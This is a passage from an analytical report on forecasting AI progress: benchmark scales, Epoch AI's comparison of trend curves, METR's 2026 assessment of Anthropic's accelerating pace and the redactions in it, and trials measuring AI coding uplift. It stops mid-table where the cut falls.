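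### Gaps in the public record

Forecasting capability from computing power requires figures for both from the same models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the public data could not support the intended analysis without strong assumptions. The paper instead audits those data up to 12 August 2026. It covers 62 selected systems, including 27 closed ones, which their developers do not release for download.

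| Systems in the audit | Training computation known | METR 50% time horizon known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 closed | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| 35 open-weight | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| All 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

None of the closed 2026 models in the sample has a figure for training computation, and these are the models forecasters most want to understand. A line fitted to the seven models with complete data mostly describes an earlier period, and it can't separate the effect of computation from that of better algorithms or data.

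Changing a benchmark can also change the measured rate of progress. Costa compared seven models on the older and newer versions of METR's task suite and fitted a line to the logarithms of their time horizons. A slope of 1 would mean that a doubling on the old version is also a doubling on the new one. The estimate was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. If horizons double every 4 months on the old version, they double every 3.3 months on the new one for the same models (2.9 to 3.9 months across the confidence interval).

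Seven models are too few to measure the slope well. The comparison could reliably detect that the slope differed from 1 only if the difference was around 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would require 23 to 31 models tested on both versions, depending on the benchmark.

The audit's capability data also come from few sources. Of its 71 quantitative results, 52 (73.2%) come from METR, which matches two time horizons, at 50% and 80% success, for each of 26 systems. By a standard measure of concentration, the data are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 sources of equal size. An error in METR's tasks or scoring could therefore shift most of the results in the same direction.

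These figures describe Costa's sample, which the paper doesn't claim is complete. The ECI is less exposed to both problems because it draws on dozens of benchmarks and doesn't assume that two versions of a benchmark share a scale, but it still needs models tested on both old and new benchmarks. Costa still considers forecasting possible, and asks forecasters to treat a forecast that gives a date as a claim about the measurements behind it, including how they are joined.

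### What equal steps on the scale mean

To say that progress has become twice as fast is to compare two gains. Whether the comparison holds depends on the scale. In the table, models A, B and C are invented and came out a year apart:

| Scale | A | B | C | Gain from A to B | Gain from B to C | Second gain relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index value | 130 | 140 | 160 | 10 | 20 | 2 times |
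| Half the index value, plus 50 | 115 | 120 | 130 | 5 | 10 | 2 times |
| Hours, doubling every 5 index points | 1 | 4 | 64 | 3 | 60 | 20 times |
| log₂(index value − 120) | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 1 | 1 | equal |

The models are in the same order on all four scales. Halving the index value and adding 50 is a linear conversion, so progress still doubles in speed. The other two conversions are nonlinear. Progress becomes twenty times as fast under one and doesn't speed up at all under the other.

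The ECI gets its scale from the logistic curve that relates capability to benchmark scores. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 70% and 90% on a benchmark. If capability rose in proportion to the score, the two gains would be equal. On the logistic curve, the second gain is about 1.6 times the first, because each further point takes more capability near the maximum. The logistic shape is a reasonable assumption, but there is little evidence for it in the benchmark scores. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, cut off at the ends, instead of the logistic curve. The two versions explained almost the same share of the variation, 0.864 and 0.868.

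Lewis considers the exact curve a relatively minor problem. Index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so other common curves would give similar overall results. He is more concerned that the ECI uses the same shape of curve for every benchmark, varying only its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores would determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

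A model's value on the index has to fit its scores on several benchmarks at once, which rules out many distortions. Ho and colleagues' one-year test of their trend line also suggests that earlier index values help to predict later ones. But that doesn't establish that a 10-point gain represents the same improvement in usefulness or intelligence at every level.

Critics of benchmark scales disagree about whether time horizons avoid the problem. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is less critical of them, because hours are a natural unit that exists outside the test. Lewis replies that hours can't be proportional to capability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, the 426-minute gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

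The choice of scale affects forecast dates less than it affects rates of progress. If 5 index points always correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a straight line on the index and an exponential curve in hours give the same date for a 64-hour time horizon. The forecaster still has to choose the scale on which the trend is straight, and that choice affects the date.

### What the benchmarks leave out

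Tasks that a computer can check automatically are easy to score, so benchmarks contain many of them. Developers can use the same kind of check to train models. An index built mostly from such tasks is therefore likely to overstate progress on work that needs human judgement, such as designing evaluations, which METR found models still do poorly.

Adding more benchmarks helps only if they differ. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests that twenty benchmarks with the same trend may provide about as much evidence as three independent ones, because their designers respond to the same pressures. Designers want tests that distinguish between current models, and tests that the best models fail attract attention. The *ADELE technical blog* likewise objects that factor analyses of AI use too few kinds of benchmark to represent all cognitive tasks. Zhu's results partly address these concerns,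 since the average score on other benchmarks predicted scores on the economic ones well. But all twelve benchmarks came from one leaderboard, and the results don't show whether any of them predicts performance in an actual job.

Developers can also train for particular benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues found that nearly all the gains specific to an instruction-following benchmark came from how developers had tuned the models. Larger models were not significantly better at the skill specific to that benchmark once the researchers controlled for general ability and tuning. Such tuning can be legitimate, since users want models that follow instructions, but it misleads forecasters when it raises the score without improving performance on similar real tasks. Epoch AI proposes checking for this with an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for, but outsiders can't tell which benchmarks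 are unusual because they don't know what the training data contained.

Some benchmarks contain faulty questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. These faulty tests lower scores, but OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores.

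Faulty questions can distort an index considerably when a model scores near the top of a benchmark. If 16% of the problems are impossible to pass, a model that solves 98% of the rest scores 82% overall. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.2 and a maximum of 100%, that score would place the model about 8 points above the benchmark's difficulty instead of 19. Lewis notes that Epoch can lower the maximum for a benchmark, but it needs to know by how much. Including dozens of benchmarks also limits the distortion, because a single faulty one has only a small weight.

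Contamination, in which models have seen test questions in training, seems to affect rates more than rankings. In a price index that Zhu built from benchmark scores, removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the models' ranking (rank correlation 0.998), but it shifted the index's annual rate of change by 0.49 log points, a factor of about 1.6.

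## Has progress sped up? Epoch's comparison of trend lines, April 2026

Even with an agreed scale, people can't tell whether progress has sped up just by looking at a chart. Frontier models come out at irregular intervals, their index values are uncertain by several points, and two strong releases in a row can look like a new trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight curves to four measures of capability and compares how well each curve predicts models released later.

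### Four measures

Epoch used the ECI, which it extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. On the logarithmic scale, an upward bend means the time horizon is doubling faster.

Epoch built the other two measures for the report. Its mathematics index applies the ECI's formula to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks, using questions from MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME, FrontierMath and MathArena's competition problems. The last index uses WeirdML V2, a newer version of the unusual machine-learning problems, and corrects for lucky guesses and for questions on which a perfect score is impossible.

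Only METR's measure depends on how long tasks take humans, so a speed-up that also appears in the other measures can't be an artefact of METR's timings. But the ECI and the mathematics index overlap, because Ho and colleagues included MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, among other benchmarks, in the original version of the ECI. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

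### Eight candidate curves

In the formulas below, $y$ is the measure and $t$ is the number of years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $y = a + bt$ | Constant |
| Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Line with at most one bend | Straight before and after the bend | Changes once |
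| Log-augmented line | $y = a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Rises by the same amount each time $t$ doubles |
| Quadratic | $y = a + bt + ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | $y = a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | Keeps rising, at a pace that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $y = a + be^{ct}$ | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | $y = a + \frac{b}{t_0 - t}$ | Quadruples each time the period left until $t_0$ halves |

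The hyperbolic curve becomes infinite at $t_0$, a finite date, so a good fit would suggest that growth is about to become explosive.

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. All four curves here rise at 14 index points a year at the start:

| Curve | Gain after 1 year | Gain after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 14 | 70 |
| Quadratic, with a rate that rises by 2 points a year every year | 15 | 95 |
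| Exponential, with a rate that rises by 20% every year | 15 | 114 |
| Hyperbolic, infinite after 6 years | 17 | 420 |

The forecasts are within 3 points of each other after one year, which is about the uncertainty in a single top model's index value, but they are far apart after five years.

None of the trend lines Epoch compared levels off. An S-shaped curve is nearly straight around its middle, so it could fit recent data about as well as a straight line and still predict a plateau. Epoch's comparison addresses whether progress has sped up so far, and any of its results would be compatible with a later slowdown.

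### Testing each curve on later data

The simplest way to choose a curve, picking the one closest to the existing points, favours complicated curves. A line with a bend can never fit worse than a straight line, because setting the bend to zero makes it straight. Statisticians compensate with scores such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalise a curve for each extra number estimated from the data.

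Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, took this approach with the 17 models that had set a new record on an extended ECI between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch tested 5,000 dates for a single bend, and 8 April 2024 fit best. The bent line had a BIC of 47.0 and the straight line 50.4 (lower is better), which corresponds to odds of about 6 to 1 for the bend. That is decent evidence, but Epoch compared the bent line only with a straight one, not with a smoothly accelerating curve.

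For the April report Epoch turned to expanding-window cross-validation. On the ECI it works like this:

1. Fit each curve to the models that came out by June 2024.
2. Extend the curves and compare their predictions with the models of the following six months.
3. Compute each curve's error by squaring the misses, averaging them and taking the square root. If a curve predicts 140 and 143 and the models score 143 and 147, the misses are 3 and 4 and the error is about 3.5 points.
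4. Add the next observation to the data, fit the curves again and repeat until the data run out.
5. Average each curve's errors over all the rounds. The curve with the lowest average wins.

This tests each curve as a forecast made before the results are known. A curve that bends to follow random variation in the early data will usually predict worse than a simpler one, because the same variation won't recur in the later data. Epoch also measured errors on the next release alone and over 3, 9 and 12 months, but it chose six months as its main test in advance, so it could not pick whichever period favoured a particular curve. Six months is still a short period for judging forecasts several years ahead.

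More frequent releases can look like faster progress even if capability rises no faster. Epoch therefore prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in daily values between record-setting models. It also checked for near ties by dropping one observation at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily versions, and ranking the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns was also counted among the best performers. Epoch calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

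### Three measures sped up and one did not

The ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of a speed-up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Across the three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as the others. These broad conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

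On each measure, however, several other upward-bending curves did nearly as well, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't determine a precise growth rate. Even if progress has sped up, the new rate could be steady or still rising.

The winning pair of lines also depended on hindsight, which cross-validation can't correct for. Epoch knew about reasoning models when it chose its candidates, but nobody could have drawn a line for them in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released the first ones.

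Later models provide a fairer test, but so far only over a short period. In September 2026 Epoch AI refitted the two lines to the ECI, using 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 without reasoning. The lines are 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models were released, so the initial jump was equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. Epoch also calculated that, if the faster line continues, a frontier model released in mid-November 2026 would have a 90% chance of scoring between about 164 and 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 173.4, near the top of that range.

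On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. One explanation is that the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, but they have not focused on tasks with such tight limits. The other explanation is that the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which makes a change in slope hard to detect.

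If the first explanation is right, the speed-up may be limited to skills that developers train for. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks without such checks. The WeirdML result is too weak to confirm this, but it is a good reason not to assume that progress has sped up on all kinds of work.

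### When the trend changed

Estimates of when progress sped up vary by months even when they use the same measure. Epoch AI's earlier analysis put the speed-up in METR's time horizons in October 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts it around February or March 2024. When the post's author refitted the line after removing data points at random, the middle half of the dates ran from February to May 2024, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier.

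Epoch's 90% interval for when the ECI trend sped up runs from March 2023 to August 2024, before the first reasoning models. At first sight this suggests that reasoning models can't have caused the speed-up, and the LessWrong author found several models without reasoning on the faster trend.

But Epoch's earlier fit forced the two parts of the line to meet. If capability jumped in September 2024 and then rose faster, a line that can't jump has to bend early to reach the higher level in time. The figures from Epoch's September refit show by how much. The two lines were 4.7 points apart when reasoning models appeared, and their slopes differ by about 7.8 points a year. Extended backwards, they meet

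$$\frac{4.7}{7.8} \approx 0.6 \text{ years}$$

earlier, in February 2024. A bend in the spring of 2024 is thus roughly what a jump in September would produce. It is also what we would see if progress had really sped up that spring. One reader of the LessWrong post suspected that Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, unusually good at programming.

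### How soon a new speed-up would show

Ho and colleagues simulated data with a known trend to find out how long it would take to detect a speed-up. In their main example, capability rises steadily from 2020 and twice as fast from the start of 2027, while new benchmarks get harder at a constant rate. Each simulated model has scores on a quarter of the benchmarks. They estimated capabilities from these scores and fitted a line with one bend to the estimates for the best models. They counted a speed-up as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

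With moderate noise, the method detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months when all models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long on average. The method detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations without any speed-up, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and length of the data. If real speed-ups occurred in 10 out of 100 periods and the method caught every one, it would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to prompt further investigation.

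The two-to-three-month figure also assumes an abrupt speed-up. The simulated trend changed on a single day, and the method tested for exactly one bend. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous. If AI systems gradually took over more of the research that improves them, progress would speed up gradually too, and the slopes on either side of any one date would differ less. An acceleration would then probably take longer to detect.

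When the researchers ran the method on real scores, they found a bend in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. Their threshold for detecting a speed-up was 2, so the one that Epoch later confirmed on three measures would have narrowly missed it.

### What caused the change

The distinction between reasoning and non-reasoning models partly reflects several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers let models use more computation to answer each question, did more reinforcement learning after the initial training, and produced models that write out their reasoning. Epoch AI notes that these changes were correlated but not identical. A curve fitted to release dates can't show how much each change contributed.

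The division matters for a forecast because some causes can be used up. If developers sped up progress by moving computation into reinforcement learning, the boost should fade once that training takes a large share of the total. The post *METR Time Horizons* includes a scenario like this, in which time horizons double every three and a half months for a while, then return to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026. Until the slowdown, the data would look the same as if the faster trend were going to last.

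The same problem arose in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos seemed to show six months of progress in two months on the company's own version of the ECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers four explanations. The result could be a fluke, in which case the next models should fall back to the old trend. Anthropic could have increased training computation by an unusually large amount, which would bring later gains forward without raising the long-run rate. Models could be learning general skills for long tasks, in which case the faster pace should continue on those tasks. Or AI could be speeding up Anthropic's researchers, which might make progress faster still.

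Todd found the first two most plausible. His main argument against the last relied on an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that AI had made researchers' work about 1.6 times as productive. Since research also needs computing power, Todd expected this to make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, too little to explain Mythos.

Public scores also leave out models that a company has built but not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz concedes that the public record could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. He argues that this reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR's estimate, quoted in The Indian Express, that progress at Anthropic has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before also relies on such models.

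## METR's assessment of Anthropic's rate of progress, November 2026

People outside an AI company learn about its models late. Anthropic finished training one model in July 2026 but had not released it by early November, so a trend line through its public releases understated what the company could do. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal records to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. It published its conclusions on 5 November.

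### What access METR had

METR's team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

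The records included benchmark scores for models that no outsider had used. The Indian Express names three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October. Because unreleased models have no release date, METR dated each one by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it could not rerun the benchmarks.

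METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests for data and did so in a few cases, according to METR's account in the post by Zvi Mowshowitz. The interviews also left out some particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considered the company's best informed on measuring acceleration, collected data and commented on the analysis. METR therefore understood the data better than an outsider could, but it relied on Anthropic to supply and explain them.

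### Comparing growth before and after October 2025

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which also covers the company's unreleased models. METR estimated how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before October 2025 and how fast they rose afterwards. The acceleration is the ratio of the two slopes:

$$a = \frac{r_{\text{after}}}{r_{\text{before}}}$$

METR gives several figures for the acceleration, and they describe different things:

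| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | AECI growth since October 2025 relative to earlier growth, main analysis |
| 1.1x to 2.9x | The same ratio under other analysis choices |
| 1.4x | The same ratio with models from all developers included |
| About 2x (1.3x or 3x would not surprise METR) | METR's overall judgement of Anthropic's pace in October 2026 on well-specified tasks |

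METR illustrates the main result by equating the past year's benchmark gains with those between October 2023 and October 2025, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The 1.9 figure is a ratio of slopes, so using it assumes that equal steps on the index represent equal progress.

A ratio of 1.9 could come from a lasting change of pace or from a single jump. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index rose by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 19 points over the following year. It may have risen steadily at the new pace, or one exceptional model may have added 9 points in April 2026 while the underlying pace stayed at 10 points a year. In the six months after April, the index would gain 9.5 points in the first case and 5 in the second.

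Distinguishing these two paths requires models finished after the jump. According to Brinsa, the newer unreleased models made a lasting change seem more plausible to METR, but the evidence is not conclusive. In the example, the paths differ by 4.5 points over six months, and on Epoch's public index the interval for a single top model extends about 3 points to either side.

### Why other choices give other ratios

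The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models in the fit or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The assumption matters because nobody observes difficulty directly. If a method spreads the hardest tasks further apart, the same scores put recent models further ahead of older ones, which makes the later slope steeper. Placing those tasks closer together makes it flatter. Progress sped up in all of METR's versions, but at 1.1 the speed-up would be too small to matter much for a forecast. The narrower interval therefore makes the result look more certain than it is.

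If the later slope stays the same, the earlier one must be about 36% steeper for the ratio to fall from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case its models improved less than the AECI suggests and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Other companies' scores would then partly reflect training for the tests, and Anthropic's models alone would be the better guide to real progress.

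Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raises the opposite suspicion, that Anthropic may optimise its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks. This would inflate its scores on them relative to Epoch's independent tests. METR saw the internal scores but could not run the models on fresh tests, so it could not fully rule this out.

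On Epoch's public index, the frontier rose by 23.4 points in about fifteen months, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5.2 in mid-November 2026. That is 18.7 points a year, about 1.3 times Epoch's trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. The comparison is crude because it uses one model at each end, and because the trend already includes much of the later period, which lowers the ratio. Still, public data from the whole industry fit the 1.4 better than the 1.9.

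### METR's overall judgement

METR's figure of about 2x is a judgement by its staff, based on the interviews and the redacted evidence as well as the AECI. It compares Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project agreed with the figure. The range of 1.3 to 3 was not calculated from the benchmark scores, so it does not apply to the 1.9.

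The range is wide. Gains that took two years at the old pace would take about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace, a year at twice that pace, and 8 months at three times that pace.

METR explains in its summary (translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*) that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power. Other inputs would probably have to rise a great deal to make up for this. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The staff who arrived at 2x had therefore not expected that result, which counts modestly in the estimate's favour.

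### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration was training computation. Companies use more of it every year, which makes models better, but the earlier trend in capability already includes the effect of that growth. Computation could explain the acceleration only if it had grown faster than before. METR had Anthropic's figures and was confident that this had not caused the acceleration.

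Outsiders could not have established this. Forecasting AI Futures considered above-trend use of computing power a possible cause of the jump at Mythos Preview, partly because leaks described the model as the first of a new, larger class. The analysis could not test the idea because there were no reliable estimates of the computing power used.

With computing power ruled out, the remaining explanations are AI assistance, hiring and other improvements in research. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It had no decisive evidence for this share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they tried far more with AI. Another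 thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR gave little weight to informal staff polls, in which employees estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times on average. It found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but this is weak evidence, because staff could still have reported that AI helped them a great deal if hiring had caused most of the acceleration.

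The 80% is easier to interpret with some arithmetic. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it is 100% above the old pace, and AI would account for 80 of those percentage points. Without AI, the company would be progressing at 1.2 times the old pace, so AI makes its progress

$$\frac{2}{1.2} \approx 1.7$$

times as fast as it would otherwise be. This assumes that AI contributed little during the earlier period. If AI was already speeding up research by 10% then, the factor is 1.8.

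METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the faster pace of late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. This fits the timing, because if AI assistance grew gradually while the pace rose quickly, something else must have caused much of the initial rise.

But AI's growing share fits poorly with a trend line that has one constant slope after October 2025. If the extra pace was constant and AI's share of it rose from 40% to 80%, the contribution of the other causes must have fallen from 60% to 20%, as it might if they were one-time gains. If the other causes did not fade, the pace must have kept rising after October 2025, and a single slope understates the pace a year later. METR acknowledges evidence that some growth rates have recently increased further, but the benchmark data cover too short a period to distinguish between these possibilities.

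So far, AI has contributed mainly by helping people do research. EconoTimes reports that METR found AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks independently. Staff did describe early signs of more autonomous work.

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as limits on algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments, and found no significant bottleneck. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that the present pace will continue, though it is a reason not to count on a slowdown.

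### Reasons the estimate could be wrong

Like other indices built from tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, the AECI may overstate progress on work that is harder to define. METR limits its judgement to well-specified tasks for this reason. If models improved twice as fast at coding exercises but no faster at choosing which experiment to run, the AECI would rise nearly twice as fast.

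METR also mentions contrary evidence that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world impact. The two concerns are compatible, since a small gain in a model's score may bring it to a level of reliability at which it suddenly becomes useful for a whole class of work.

Outsiders can't determine Anthropic's rate of progress from its usage data. Naam's criticism of benchmark trends in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses little if any of that data, because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His evidence is therefore a reason to be cautious about the AECI, but it doesn't measure how fast Anthropic is progressing.

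The baseline is also uncertain, because METR saw reasons to think that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If so, part of the acceleration is Anthropic returning to a normal pace or catching up with its competitors. The lower ratio for all developers supports this explanation. The baseline matters little for forecasting Anthropic's next models, which depends on the new pace, but it is very important for judging whether AI has sped up research.

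Choosing October 2025 as the break also raises a statistical problem. METR began its work ten months later, when scores for most of the later period already existed. An analyst who puts the break where the data seem to bend will, on average, exaggerate the difference between the two slopes. Simulations by Ho and colleagues showed that a search for a bend can easily find one that does not exist. METR had other evidence for a change, but the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 does not account for the choice of date. Scores from models that Anthropic finishes after October 2026 would be a cleaner test, because nobody could have used them to choose the break.

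### Anthropic's own statements

In an earlier review, in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section drew on a small survey of employees, and the survey's framing and coarse questions made the answers hard to interpret. METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

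Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer contributed per day, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) updated the company's threshold for the automation of AI research. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than before, because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate.

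METR also read the private version, which was worded less firmly. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

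The public sentence could have been true, because it compares research with AI to research without it, whereas METR's 2x compares progress now with progress in an earlier period. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI multiplies progress by about 1.7, as calculated above, which is below 2. But a reader of the public report would have learned only that the factor was under 2, not that the company's own estimate was so close to 2.

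This matters because Anthropic ties safety decisions to its thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed low catastrophic risks, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold at the time. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, it looked as though the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

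Anthropic has also published estimates of its speed-up in system cards, the technical documents on capabilities and safety that accompany its major models. Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the Claude Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 times from the Claude Haiku 5.5 card. METR's 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because METR included data from newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Adding a few more models therefore raised the ratio by 0.2. This is consistent with a pace that was still rising, but so few models can't establish that.

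### The redacted evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and identify which findings depended on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It conceded that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

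The redactions weaken some conclusions more than others. The AECI comparison is largely public, and the published chart shows both released and unreleased models. The overall judgement of 2x, the share due to AI and the search for bottlenecks depend more on redacted material. For those conclusions, readers have to rely on METR's word and a description of what is missing.

Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. That inference calls for caution, because METR warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it.

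Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day of publication. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

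The safety argument is reasonable, since a description of which uses of AI improve training most would help any competitor. It also coincides with the commercial interest of Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted. Letting more independent evaluators see the full evidence would address part of the problem without making the evidence public. Mowshowitz supports a stronger measure, a subpoena from Congress.

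McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its scaling policy. He considers the details of what drives the speed-up too sensitive to share, so the analysis is likely to add more about how fast Anthropic is progressing than about why.

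## Forecasting from how much AI speeds up its own developers

METR could only guess how much of Anthropic's faster progress came from AI. Other forecasters start by estimating that contribution as uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up a person's or a team's work. With an uplift of 2x, a two-hour job takes one hour. The forecasters then extrapolate the growth in uplift until it reaches a level at which a company could do without its programmers. The extrapolation is simple, but uplift is hard to measure. Published estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from below 1x, meaning that AI slowed people down, to 12x.

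### Two trials of AI coding tools

*Not So Fast*, from Second Thoughts, describes the design of a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large projects into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI use. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* reports that most of the developers used Cursor Pro, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

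METR used the estimates to compare tasks of different sizes. Because the developers made them before the draw, any optimism should have affected both groups of tasks equally. Relative to the estimates, tasks with AI took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by 20%.

The slowdown applies to tools that developers have since replaced and people working on mature projects. The mistaken belief matters more for forecasting, because most later estimates of uplift come from asking people how much faster they are. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, told Davison that the trial doesn't explain the gap between belief and result.

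METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. Uplift is the old task time divided by the new one, so an 18% reduction in task time is an uplift of 1/0.82, or about 1.22.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
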